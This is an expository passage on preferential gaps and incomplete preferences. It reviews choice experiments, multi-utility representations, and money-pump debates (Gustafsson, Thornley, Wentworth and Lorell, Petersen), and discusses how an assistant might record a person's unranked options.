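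Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment to rule out hedging more directly. They asked 218 students in Toronto to bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each bet, students stated what known chance of winning the prize they considered equally good, and they could give a range instead of a single number. To settle payment, the researchers drew a known chance at random. If it was above the range, the student received that chance, and if it was below, the student received the bet. If it was inside the range, a coin toss decided which of the two the student received. Students also chose directly between the two bets and could split their choice in any proportion, such as taking each bet with a probability of one half.

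Suppose a student gives a range of 45 to 55 percent for both bets. Complete preferences can't explain this, even for someone who likes to hedge:

1. At 55 percent, the student has accepted a coin toss between the left bet and a 55 percent chance of the prize, when they could have had the 55 percent chance outright. They have done the same with the right bet.
2. If their preferences are complete, they must find each of these coin tosses at least as good as the 55 percent chance.
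3. Someone who likes to hedge will then find an even blend of the two coin tosses at least as good as well.
4. The blend gives the left bet a quarter of the time, the right bet a quarter of the time, and the 55 percent chance the other half. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so together they contribute 25 percentage points. The known chance contributes 27.5.
5. The student would therefore find a 52.5 percent chance of the prize at least as good as a 55 percent chance, which is absurd.

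The contradiction disappears if the student has a gap in their preferences, because step 2 no longer follows. In that case, they accepted the coin toss because they couldn't rank the bet against the known chance, and accepting it doesn't mean they found it at least as good.

Students split their choice between the bets in 63 percent of rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32 percent of these splits to indifference and classify another 38 percent as consistent with hedging under complete preferences. They attribute the remaining 30 percent, which fit neither explanation, to gaps. This estimate is cautious because people whose answers fit complete preferences may still have gaps. The test does rely on other assumptions, including that preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity and that students considered each question separately.

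One comparison within the experiment shows how a gap differs from a tie. Students saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles, each with almost the same areas, and bet on the larger shape in each pair. They did about equally well, with 58 percent correct for the squares and 55 percent for the rectangles, though they had to judge only one length to compare the squares and two to compare the rectangles. For the squares, half the students valued both bets at exactly 50 percent, and 32 percent gave a range for at least one bet. For the rectangles, only 18 percent said exactly 50 percent, and 54 percent gave a range. A second dimension seems to turn ties into gaps even when the judgment is no harder. But measuring the shapes with a ruler would close every gap in this experiment, so we learn less from it about conflicts between values than from Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles.

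### What forcing a choice does

In a forced choice, the person must pick one option and can't answer "I can't say". Nielsen and Rigotti asked their subjects about every pair of gambles twice, once with all four answers available and once as a forced choice. Of the forced choices, 4.0 percent violated transitivity. When subjects could report ties and gaps, 1.7 percent of their stated preferences did, or 3.3 percent if violations involving ties are included. Forcing a choice therefore makes people's answers less coherent, but the gaps they know about explain only a little of the difference. Of the violations in the forced choices, 29 percent involved a pair that the subject had elsewhere marked as a tie or a gap, compared with 22 percent of the choices without a violation.

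In the headset experiment, too, people who had to choose were less consistent, with 57 percent making fully consistent choices, against 71 percent of those who could wait. Part of the difference arose because people who could wait made fewer choices and so had fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of people who would have looked consistent by choosing at random from the same menus, which reduced the difference from 14 percentage points to about 4. In a separate experiment with money lotteries, they found no significant overall difference.

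Subjects also filled in a questionnaire about indecisiveness. Forcing made almost no difference in the least indecisive third, where consistency was 70 percent when subjects were forced to choose and 72 percent when they were free to wait. In the most indecisive third, consistency was 47 percent when forced and 78 percent when free to wait. We would expect this pattern if forcing mainly affects people who have gaps, although the mechanical effect may also be larger for people who put off more choices.

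Nielsen and Rigotti's figure that up to 98 percent of people have incomplete preferences also comes from forced choices. When subjects had stated a definite preference in the free version, they picked the other gamble in the forced version 14 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti treat each of these reversals as a gap the subject may not have been aware of. Ninety-five percent of subjects had at least one reversal, and adding those who reported a gap directly brings the total to 98 percent. To support this reading, Nielsen and Rigotti show that reversals were more common for pairs where more people said they didn't know, with a correlation of about 0.8.

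There are good reasons to doubt this reading. One reversal is enough to put a person in the 98 percent, and each person had about 45 chances to make one. Someone with complete preferences who accidentally reversed only 5 percent of their answers would still have about a 90 percent chance of at least one reversal. Accidents also seem to have been common. When one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word turned out to be, subjects failed to rank it higher 11 percent of the time. People with complete preferences could also produce the correlation, if they hesitated most and made the most accidental reversals over gambles they found nearly equal. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't tell reversals caused by gaps from reversals caused by random variation in choice. A system that recorded every reversal as a gap would discard many preferences that people really have.

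### Designing the question

An interviewer or an AI assistant should offer four answers: the person prefers the first option, prefers the second, finds them equally good, or can't rank them. People who compare outputs to train AI models usually get only the first two. The wording of the last answer matters. Cettolin and Riedl's subjects had to call themselves indifferent to avoid choosing, so that answer could mean either that they found the options equally good or that they couldn't rank them. "I don't know how I rank them" is better, but it suggests that a ranking exists. "I can't rank them" leaves the cause open, and the interviewer can ask about it next. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people why they had reported gaps, 75 percent said they hadn't known which gamble they preferred, and 17 percent said they hadn't known how to compare the two.

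People also need to know what will happen if they say they can't rank two options. If the assistant will then decide for them, some will pick an answer just to keep control. It is better to promise that the assistant will draw no conclusion about that pair, and to keep that promise when fitting a model to their other answers.

A tired person may choose "I can't rank them" to get through the questions faster. To discourage this, the answer should take as much effort to select as the others, and its place on the screen should vary. Timing helps too. Answers that come from fatigue should be quick and should cluster near the end, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects took longest over the gaps they reported, at 10.5 seconds on average against 8.8 for a preference. (That difference was only marginally significant, so timing can't settle an individual case.)

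To detect errors, the interviewer can include a few pairs with an obvious answer, such as job A against the same job with worse pay, and can repeat some of the real questions later. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) repeats the same menus without feedback to see whether people's choices become more consistent or keep varying as indifference would allow. If someone picks job A on Monday and job B on Thursday, the interviewer should show them both answers and ask which one stands, if either does. The person can then correct a slip, or has another chance to say that they can't rank the two jobs.

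Experiments should offer a coin toss separately, so that people who enjoy leaving things to chance don't have to report a gap to get one. Charging a little for the toss helps to identify these people, since someone with a gap has no obvious reason to pay for it when they could pick either option for free.

The interviewer can separate a gap from a tie by running the small-improvement test in steps, as Cettolin and Riedl did with their urn. The number of steps before the person states a preference shows how far the gap extends.

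## Recording a gap: expected utility without completeness

Once someone has told an assistant that they can't rank two jobs, the assistant needs a way to store that answer. A single utility function can't represent it, but economists have developed several versions of expected utility theory that don't require completeness. These versions differ in how much of the person's preferences we can recover from the mathematics.

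### One function that respects every preference

Aumann looked for a single utility function that never contradicts the person. Let p and q be lotteries, meaning options that give each possible outcome a known probability, and let E(p, u) be the expected utility of p under the function u. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, writes Aumann's requirement as two conditions:

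- If the person prefers p to q, then E(p, u) > E(q, u).
- If the person is indifferent between p and q, then E(p, u) = E(q, u).

With finitely many outcomes, such a function exists for any preferences that satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity (the last two are discussed below). In 1964 Aumann reported that one of the original theorems in the general theory was false as stated, though it holds under a stronger continuity assumption.

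In the jobs example, any income weight strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a function of this kind. An assistant that uses such a function to choose a job will never choose one when the person prefers another on offer. One function is therefore enough if the assistant only has to choose.

Aumann's function is a poor record of incomplete preferences, however, because it gives a preferred option a higher score, but an option can also score higher without being preferred. At a weight of 0.5, A+ scores 0.1 higher than both A and B, yet the person prefers A+ to A and can't rank A+ against B. The function completes the person's preferences, so the scores don't show where the gaps were.

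### A set of functions that keeps the gaps

In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok replaced the single function with a set of utility functions, U:

p ≽ q if and only if E(p, u) ≥ E(q, u) for every u in U.

This condition is both necessary and sufficient, so the set U determines the preferences exactly. If every function in U gives p and q the same expected utility, the person is indifferent. If one function gives p the higher expected utility and another gives q the higher, the pair is a gap. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, interprets the rule as unanimity among a family of complete rankings.

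For the jobs, U contains one function for each income weight w from 0.4 to 0.6. If moving from one job to another gains g points of income and loses c points of family time, utility changes by wg − (1 − w)c. This change is smallest when w is 0.4, so the new job is at least as good at every weight if 0.4g ≥ 0.6c, that is, if the gain is at least 1.5 times the loss. The change is largest when w is 0.6, so the old job is at least as good at every weight if the gain is at most two thirds of the loss. Between those limits, some functions rank the new job higher and others rank the old job higher.

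Moving from B to A, A+ or A− gives ratios of 1, 1.05 and 0.95 respectively, so all three pairs are gaps. The person ranks A+, A and A− by pay, so the set ranks three of the six pairs among these four jobs and leaves the other three unranked.

The set also ranks gambles. Take a compromise job C at (5.8, 4.8), which totals 5.2 at a weight of 0.4 and 5.4 at 0.6. The person can't rank C against A or B. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected total of 5.4 at 0.4 and 5.6 at 0.6. This is 0.2 more than C's total at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so the person prefers the coin toss. A list of the pairs of jobs the person can't rank wouldn't show this preference.

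### Why the axioms are enough

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok need two axioms besides transitivity and the trivial assumption that every lottery is at least as good as itself. Independence requires that mixing lotteries p and q with the same third lottery in the same proportion never changes how they compare. So if a person can't rank job A against job B, they also can't rank a 10 percent chance of A against a 10 percent chance of B when they would otherwise get job C. The axiom is plausible for lotteries but not for mixtures in general. McCarthy and colleagues remark that few people's preferences over proportions of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy it.

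Continuity requires that if each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. This rules out absolute priorities. Someone who always puts family time first, and uses income only to break ties, prefers a job at (4, 7) plus any extra family time, however little, to a job at (8, 7). Without the extra, they prefer the job at (8, 7). But someone who refuses to trade family time for income at any exchange rate does fit the theory. They accept every weight from 0 to 1, so they rank two jobs only when one is at least as good as the other on both scores.

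The proof is geometric:

1. Write each lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. The difference p − q is then a list of gains and losses in probability. By independence, whether p ≽ q depends only on the direction of this difference.
2. Call a difference acceptable if p ≽ q. Positive multiples of acceptable differences are acceptable, and so are their sums. The acceptable differences therefore form a convex cone, a wedge with its point at zero. By continuity, the wedge includes its own edges.
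3. Take any difference outside the wedge. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat surface through zero with the wedge on one side and that difference strictly on the other. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives each outcome a number, so it is a utility function. Under this function no acceptable difference lowers expected utility, but the chosen difference does.
4. Do this for every difference outside the wedge and collect the functions. A difference is acceptable exactly when none of them counts it as a loss.

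For the jobs, we can draw the wedge using changes in the two scores instead of probabilities. One edge is the trade that gains 3 points of income for 2 of family time, and the other is the trade that gains 3 points of family time for 2 of income. The perpendiculars to these edges are the functions with weights 0.4 and 0.6. The move from B to A, 4 points of income for 4 of family time, and its reverse both fall outside the wedge. If the preferences were complete, the wedge would widen to at least a half-plane, and every move or its reverse would fall inside.

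### What goes wrong when a gap is coded as a tie

Many datasets have no code for a gap, but entering "no preference" as equal utility can produce the contradiction behind the small-improvement argument. In the jobs example, A and A+ would each have the same utility as B, although the person prefers A+ to A. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø 2020) avoids this with a stricter definition of indifference, under which two options are equally good only if everything preferred to either one is also preferred to the other. A and B fail this test because the person prefers A+ to A but not to B.

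A fitting program will usually produce an estimate despite the contradiction. Suppose it assumes that the person has a single income weight and treats any misfit as noise. A tie between A and B implies a weight of exactly 0.5, a tie between A+ and B implies about 0.488, and a tie between A− and B implies about 0.513. Because these weights are within 0.025 of one another, the program's estimate will be near 0.5 and look precise, even though the person gave those answers because they had no single weight. More answers of this kind will make the estimate look even more precise.

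The simple remedy is to store, for each pair of options, whether the first is at least as good as the second and, separately, whether the second is at least as good as the first. A tie is then recorded as yes to both, and a gap as no to both.

### Unsettled beliefs and unsettled values

With known probabilities, a gap can only come from the person's values. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dealt with the opposite case in 1986, in which the person has settled values but can't put a single probability on events. The name refers to Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. Bewley's person has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and prefers one option to another when it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. (Bewley also assumed that people leave the status quo only for something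 they prefer to it, which is a rule for choosing and not part of the ranking.)

People can be unsettled in both ways at once. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) wrote that a model with one set of probabilities and another of utilities, freely paired, lacked a compelling basis in axioms. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, later supplied axioms for a model that combines the two. In the version that Karni and Vierø use, with Π as the set of probability distributions, the person prefers f to g if and only if

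the expected utility of f is greater than that of g for every π in Π and every u in U.

If U contains one function, this is Bewley's model. If Π contains one distribution, only the person's values are unsettled.

For an assistant, the difference determines whether it's worth looking for more information. Suppose job A's income score of 8 is an average of 9 if the employer wins a contract and 7 if not. The person puts the chance of winning anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. If their weight on income is settled at 0.5, B totals 5.5 while A's expected total runs from 5.3 to 5.7, so the pair is a gap. Learning whether the employer won the contract closes the gap, because A will then total either 6, which is above B, or 5, which is below it.

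The person's weights now range from 0.4 to 0.6 again. If the employer wins, moving from B to A adds 5 points of income and takes away 4 of family time, a ratio of 1.25. If the employer loses, the ratio is 0.75. Both ratios lie between two thirds and 1.5, so the gap remains whether the employer wins or loses.

Karni and Vierø give a medical example in which one treatment offers 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life and the other offers 15 more years at 90 percent. A more accurate prognosis may not help a patient who doesn't know how to trade length of life against quality. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first treatment and 13.5 for the second, but if the patient never accepted that formula, the resulting ranking is only someone else's completion of the patient's preferences.

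Karni and Vierø also propose a way to measure the two sources separately. To measure unsettled beliefs, they would offer the person a choice between a bet on the contract and a lottery with known odds and the same two prizes. Because the prizes are the same, every utility function ranks the option with the better chance of the larger prize higher, so the person's values don't affect the choice. In the example, the person would have no preference when the known odds are between 0.3 and 0.7, so the measure is the width of that range, 0.4. To measure unsettled values, they would offer a choice between a lottery with known odds and various sure amounts, and record the range of amounts over which the person has no preference.

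The separation isn't perfect. Nau points out that if a person's utilities vary in scale with the state of the world, their choices change exactly as they would if their beliefs were different. Someone might bet heavily on the contract because they think the employer will win, or because money would matter more to them if the employer won. An assistant that can talk to the person should therefore ask what they believe as well as what they would choose.

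### What the record costs

Identifying a set of utilities takes more questions than identifying a single function. If family time is 3, a job with income x beats B at every weight on income above 4/x. A person who prefers a job at (10.5, 3) to B therefore rules out weights below about 0.381. Each stated preference narrows the set in this way, and Nau shows that a finite list of preferences leaves a convex set with flat sides.

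Stated preferences alone can't distinguish a gap from a question nobody asked, because neither rules out any weights. A reported gap shows how far the range of acceptable weights must extend. If the person can't rank a job at (9.5, 3) against B, at least one acceptable weight must lie below about 0.421. Together the two answers place the lower end of the range between 0.381 and 0.421. With two values, this search is needed only at the two ends of the range. More values can require many more questions, and Evren notes that the set may be infinite even when the number of outcomes is finite.

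The set isn't unique either. The two functions at weights 0.4 and 0.6 record the same preferences as the whole range between them, and multiplying one of them by 3 doesn't change those preferences. So the set contains no information about which weights the person favours. A system that averaged the two functions would get a weight of 0.5, or 0.55 if the second had been multiplied by 3.

The functions at the edges also need care because they can tie two options when the person prefers one of them. By Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's formula, the person prefers a job at (10, 3) to B, but the two tie at a weight of 0.4, so an assistant that used only the function at that weight could still pick B. Evren shows that sets of this kind typically either contain such functions or fail a technical condition called compactness.

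The remaining mathematical conditions matter less in practice. Leonetti proved that, for lotteries with finitely many possible results, suitable forms of the axioms guarantee a set of utilities when the outcomes are countable (can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). The guarantee fails when the outcomes are uncountable, but this problem doesn't arise for a system that works with a finite list of outcomes.

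The sharp ends of the range are harder to defend. Under the formula, the person prefers a job at (10, 3) to B but cannot rank a job at (9.99, 3) against B, and hardly anyone could confirm that boundary. Karni and Vierø's measures also have exact endpoints. A critic could fairly object that the theory has replaced one artificial number with two.

Still, misplacing an end of the range does less damage than recording a single weight. If the assistant records the lower end as 0.42 instead of 0.4, it invents a preference for jobs over B when family time is 3 and income is from about 9.5 to 10. If it records a single weight of 0.5, it invents a preference or a tie between B and every such job with income from about 6.7 to 10. If it records the lower end as 0.38, it treats a few real preferences as gaps, but it can correct that error by asking. When the answers leave the ends of the range in doubt,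 the assistant should record the wider range.

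## Whether coherence requires closing the gap

Even if an assistant can accurately record a gap in someone's preferences, the person might be better off without the gap. Someone who can't rank jobs A and B might swap one for the other in a way that loses money, and defenders of completeness treat that risk as a sign that the gap is irrational. If they are right, an assistant that completes the person's preferences protects the person from that loss.

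### A loss that the preferences allow

Suppose the person has an offer of job A, which scores (8, 3) for income and family time. A recruiter offers to swap it for job B, which scores (4, 7), and then to swap B for A−, the version of A with slightly worse pay. The person can't rank B against A or A−, so their preferences don't rule out either swap. But if they make both swaps, they end up with A− when they could have kept A, which they prefer. Broome's Monday and Tuesday choices had the same structure.

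In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) traces this money pump to Chang. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as one showing that people who violate a supposed requirement of rationality would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what they would face. This knowledge matters because losing to someone better informed needn't reveal any fault in a person's preferences.

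Some money pumps force a loss, while others only make one possible. Gustafsson describes a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who pays a dean $20 for each swap. After three swaps the professor has contract A again and is $60 poorer, despite having preferred to make every swap. A professor who plans ahead can escape this pump, but Gustafsson constructs another that catches even someone with foresight. In the jobs example, by contrast, the person's preferences never require a swap. If they tossed a coin at each offer, they would keep A half the time and end up with B or A− a quarter of the time each. The scheme is unreliable because the recruiter may end up giving the person B in exchange for A.

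The person can also avoid the loss by being cautious. Swapping A for B can't lead to anything they prefer to A, but it could lead to A−, which is worse. Gustafsson thinks rationality requires people who know this to refuse the first swap, and he uses this requirement to build a money pump they can't escape.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

The new money pump adds two jobs: A−−, which is job A with a larger pay cut (7.6, 3), and B−, which is job B with slightly lower pay (3.8, 7). The person can't rank A−− against B, or B− against A. They start with A, know all four offers in advance, and can keep A by refusing every offer.

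| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse | What a cautious person does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | They get A− | They face offer 2 | Accepts |
| 2 | They get A−− | They face offer 3 | Might do either |
| 3 | They get B | They face offer 4 | Accepts |
| 4 | They get B− | They keep A | Might do either |

To see why, start with the last offer and work backwards:

1. At offer 4 the person chooses between B− and A, which they can't rank, so they might take either.
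2. At offer 3 they can have B. If they refuse, they might end up with B−, which is worse than B, or with A, which they don't prefer to B. Caution tells them to take B.
3. At offer 2 they therefore choose between A−− and B. They can't rank these, so they might take either.
4. At offer 1 they can have A−. If they refuse, they might end up with A−−, which is worse, or with B, which they don't prefer to A−. Caution tells them to take A−.

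The person accepts a pay cut at the first offer, although they could have kept A. By repeating the scheme, Gustafsson can make them pay a large sum at the start.

The pump forces a loss only if rationality requires the caution. Gustafsson derives that requirement from the simpler pump, in which the person swaps A for B and then B for A−:

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because the person knew they could keep A.
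2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap isn't irrational. Only B and A− are still available, and the person doesn't prefer B.
4. So the first swap is irrational, at least when the second follows.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person will in fact choose later. So the first swap is irrational even if the person then keeps B.

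Step 3 relies on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options a person can still reach are relevant to a choice. The argument also relies on the principle that if a set of preferences would force someone to choose irrationally in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. This second principle connects the unusual series of offers to ordinary life.

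The conclusion of step 5 is hard to accept. Suppose the person is certain they will stop at B. They swap one job for another that they can't rank against it, and lose nothing by their own standards. Gustafsson admits that the verdict may seem puzzling, but points out that the derivation makes no assumptions about what the person expects to do. That is correct, but it may only show that one of the steps is wrong.

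As Raleigh noticed, Gustafsson's case for transitivity assumes completeness, the case for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and the case for continuity assumes all three. If the money-pump argument against preferential gaps fails, the rest of Gustafsson's defence of expected utility theory needs another starting point.

The argument also applies only to gaps that remain after a person has compared the options. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored the sum. So someone who has never thought about jobs A and B may already have a preference between them, in which case the assistant can help by asking them to compare the two.

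### Remembering what one has turned down

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who has proposed using gaps to design AI systems that accept being shut down, answers the pumps with a rule against choosing anything you consider worse than an option you previously turned down. In the jobs example, someone following this rule who gives up A for B won't then take A−. They don't prefer A− to B, so they can follow the rule without acting against their preferences.

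The same holds in longer series of choices, as long as the person has transitive preferences, knows what choices are coming and plans for them. Suppose they have turned down A and now face two jobs, one of which the rule forbids because it is worse than A. If they preferred the forbidden job to the other one, then by transitivity the other one would also be worse than A. But someone who planned ahead would not have turned down A to choose between two jobs that are both worse.

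The rule also blocks Gustafsson's forcing pump. Someone who has refused B at offer 3 won't take B− at offer 4, so they keep A. They also won't take A−− at offer 2 if they have refused A− at offer 1. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to A or B. A is better than A−, and B is not worse than A−, so the person no longer has a reason to pay.

Thornley uses this result against a common claim about AI. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023) describes the claim that "coherence theorems" establish that a system either maximizes a utility function or wastes resources. Thornley replies that no theorem establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes completeness as an axiom and doesn't mention losses. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, compares strategies by whether one does worse than another, but it too assumes complete preferences. That leaves money-pump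 arguments, which need debatable principles such as Separability.

The obvious objection to Thornley's rule is that it makes choices depend on the past. Suppose two people with the same preferences must choose between jobs B and A−. One gave up A to reach this choice, and the other never had A. The rule requires the first person to keep B but allows the second to take either job. Gustafsson regards the lost chance of keeping A as a sunk cost that shouldn't influence anyone once A is gone.

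Gustafsson considers several ways of sticking to a plan. One, which is close to Thornley's rule, is to follow the plan you adopted unless you prefer to depart from it. Gustafsson grants that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but asks what would be irrational about departing from a plan that you don't prefer to follow.

The past does seem to matter in some cases. In an example from Mark Machina that Gustafsson discusses, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Once the coin comes up for Abigail, the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. On this view, the past matters only when it changes something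 the person can reasonably care about, and Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care for its own sake about having been money pumped.

Sunk costs are usually a problem because they lead people to do something they now consider worse, such as sitting through a dull film because they paid for the ticket. Thornley's rule never has this effect, because it settles only choices that the person's preferences leave open, and those have to be settled somehow. Gustafsson may be right that rationality doesn't require anyone to follow the rule, but a person who only wants to avoid losses just needs to be able to follow it and to know that they will.

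### Missing a sure gain

The opposite problem arises when the person refuses to move. Suppose they have job A, and the recruiter offers B in place of A, and then the better-paid A+ in place of B. Someone who follows Bewley's assumption, and leaves the status quo only for something they prefer, will refuse B and so never reach A+, which they prefer to A.

That habit protects the person from the first pump, because they never give up A. Someone with the opposite habit, who accepts any swap they don't object to, gets A+ here but ends up with A− in the first pump. Neither habit works well in both cases, so the person does better by looking at where the whole series of swaps leads, which they can do without ranking A against B.

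Gustafsson doesn't count a missed gain as evidence of irrationality, because people with complete preferences can miss gains too. Suppose someone gets an endless series of offers, each of which adds money to what they already have, but must give everything back and pay a penalty if they accept them all. Wherever they stop, they could have had more by accepting one more offer. But this example depends on the series having no last offer. With only two offers, nothing prevents the person from reaching A+, so refusing to move looks like an avoidable mistake.

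### A contract about pizza

Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents who miss such gains have a reason to complete their preferences in advance. (Wentworth had defended the opposite view four years earlier.) In their example, the two of them, John and David, must share a pizza. They begin with one topping and get several chances to swap it for another, and either of them can veto a swap. Their utilities are:

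| Topping | John | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

As one agent, the pair prefers one topping to another only when both of them do, so their preferences work like a set of two utility functions. They prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair never gets from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would be happier with pepperoni.

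Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which each of them gives up one veto. The pair then has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Whether both of them gain depends on how often each swap comes up. To balance the two swaps, they remove each veto at random, with probabilities that keep the expected number of anchovy pizzas the same. Overall, the contract replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni.

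For a simple illustration, suppose they expect 10 chances to swap a mushroom pizza for anchovy and 30 chances to swap an anchovy pizza for pepperoni. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one third. Anchovy then gains 10 pizzas and loses 10 on average. Compared with having no contract, their total utilities change as follows:

| Result of the draw | Probability | Change for John | Change for David |
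| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David gives up his veto | 1/3 | +50 | −10 |
| David keeps his veto | 2/3 | −10 | +20 |
| Average | | +10 | +10 |

Both should want the contract before the draw, because it makes each of them better off in expectation. Afterwards, one of them is always worse off than he would have been without it. The pair counts a result as an improvement only if both agree, so neither result is an improvement on having no contract.

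Wentworth and Lorell extend the argument to any agent that prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. They call such preferences strongly incomplete. Jobs A, A+ and B are an example, as is any other trio that passes the small-improvement test. The agent can add a preference for B over A with one probability, and a preference for A+ over B with another, so that it gets B as often as before but sometimes gets A+ instead of A. If there is no such trio, "no preference" behaves like a tie, and a utility function can represent the agent. They conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that has them can expect to gain by committing to more complete ones.

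Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. One is that John and David ignore the future when they veto a swap, comparing only the pizza they have with the pizza on offer, but consider it carefully when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could still describe a short-sighted system whose preferences a designer, or evolution, had shaped in advance. It describes a person less well, because someone who understands why the contract is worth signing can also understand why anchovy is worth accepting when pepperoni comes next.

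Another problem is that John and David must agree about how often each swap will come up. If there are 90 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni instead of 30, then under the same contract David loses 10 on average while John gains 50. If they had different expectations from the start, there might be no probabilities that both would accept, although Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between John and David might help.

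John and David can also do better than they would by completing their ranking. If they know the numbers, they can agree to make all 10 swaps from mushroom to anchovy and exactly 10 of the 30 swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Each of them then gains 10 for certain. No ranking of the toppings produces this plan, because the pair accepts pepperoni for anchovy on some days and refuses it on others. Wentworth and Lorell come close to this point when they say the pair may need to commit to a policy instead of a fixed set of preferences if the value of a swap changes over time. Their argument gives an agent with incomplete preferences a good reason to plan, but a weaker reason to complete those preferences.

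A pair of people is also only loosely comparable to one person. John and David each have their own interests, and John can accept a loss on some pizzas because David makes concessions in return. The income weights 0.4 and 0.6 are only two ways of scoring the same person's jobs. If an assistant compromises between the two weights, no one has agreed to the compromise unless that person does.

### Petersen's rule

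Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies to Wentworth and Lorell with a general rule for choosing when preferences have gaps. His rule builds on Strong Maximality, a rule from Bradley (2015), who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Under Strong Maximality, people rule out every option that is worse than another available option, and then anything exactly as good as an option they have already ruled out. They may choose any option that is left.

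Bradley's rule requires only Suzumura consistency, a condition weaker than transitivity. This condition rules out cycles in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. The person in the jobs example has transitive preferences, so they meet it.

Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. At each point, a person may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

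- It passes Bradley's test among the plans still available.
- No other plan that passes this test was better than it at an earlier point.

As Petersen summarises the rule, a person should avoid any plan that was previously worse than another acceptable one. In the first pump, the person can keep A, swap once and keep B, or swap twice and get A−. At the start, A− is ruled out because it is worse than A. After the first swap, A is gone, and B and A− both pass Bradley's test because the person can't rank them. But A− was worse than A earlier, so the person must keep B. Thornley's rule also requires this.

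Petersen proves that even people who look only one step ahead are safe from pumps that force a loss when outcomes are certain, provided their preferences are Suzumura consistent and they follow Bradley's rule. Petersen also proves that if they plan ahead and use Petersen's rule, they avoid losses that their preferences allow but don't force, and they don't miss sure gains. For example, when the recruiter offers B for A and then A+ for B, the rule lets them end up with A+ or B but not with A.

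The results extend to uncertain outcomes if the person's preferences stay the same throughout. One version also requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the person plans to do after it. Another version replaces that requirement with the assumption that the person reasons backwards from the last choice, as in Gustafsson's pump. Bradley's rule alone isn't enough when people reason backwards, so Petersen's second condition is also needed.

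That condition refers to plans that are no longer available, which Gustafsson's Separability principle forbids. Petersen's theorems show that a person can keep their gaps and avoid every such loss if they give up Separability, so the theorems don't refute Gustafsson. Separability seems easier to give up than the gaps, since the only drawback is that earlier options sometimes settle a choice the person's preferences leave open.

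Petersen traces Wentworth and Lorell's different conclusion to two further assumptions. Their agent looks only at the next step, and it never switches from its default option to one that it can't rank against the default. An agent that plans ahead and is willing to make such switches doesn't need complete preferences to avoid missing gains.

### Whether the gap survives in practice

A gap might still disappear from someone's behaviour. After enough choices, a person who follows Petersen's rule could act exactly like someone with complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling.

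Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the person knows all the choices to come, or at least has probabilities for them. A hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water might set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but going to the water was also acceptable when it started.

In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen answers that no complete ranking would predict the agent's behaviour in other situations. Suppose the person chooses B from a list of A, A+ and B. We could explain this by saying that they find A+ and B equally good. But then they should always choose B+ (job B with slightly better pay) over A+, and in fact they might choose either.

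Wentworth wants to know what an AI system will do, so the plan it picks matters most to him. But an assistant meant to represent someone's values should give more weight to the plans that person found acceptable, because it will use its record of those plans to advise them about new choices.

Trammelling does occur when unexpected options appear. Suppose the person turns down a job at (9.9, 3) for B, thinking the search is over, and the recruiter then offers a job at (9, 3). The person can't rank this job against B, but it is worse than the one they turned down. If they apply Petersen's rule to everything they have ever been able to choose, they must refuse it, along with every other job that scores 3 for family time and less than 9.9 for income. The gap with B runs from about 6.7 to 10 on the income scale, so a single refusal has closed nearly all of it in practice.

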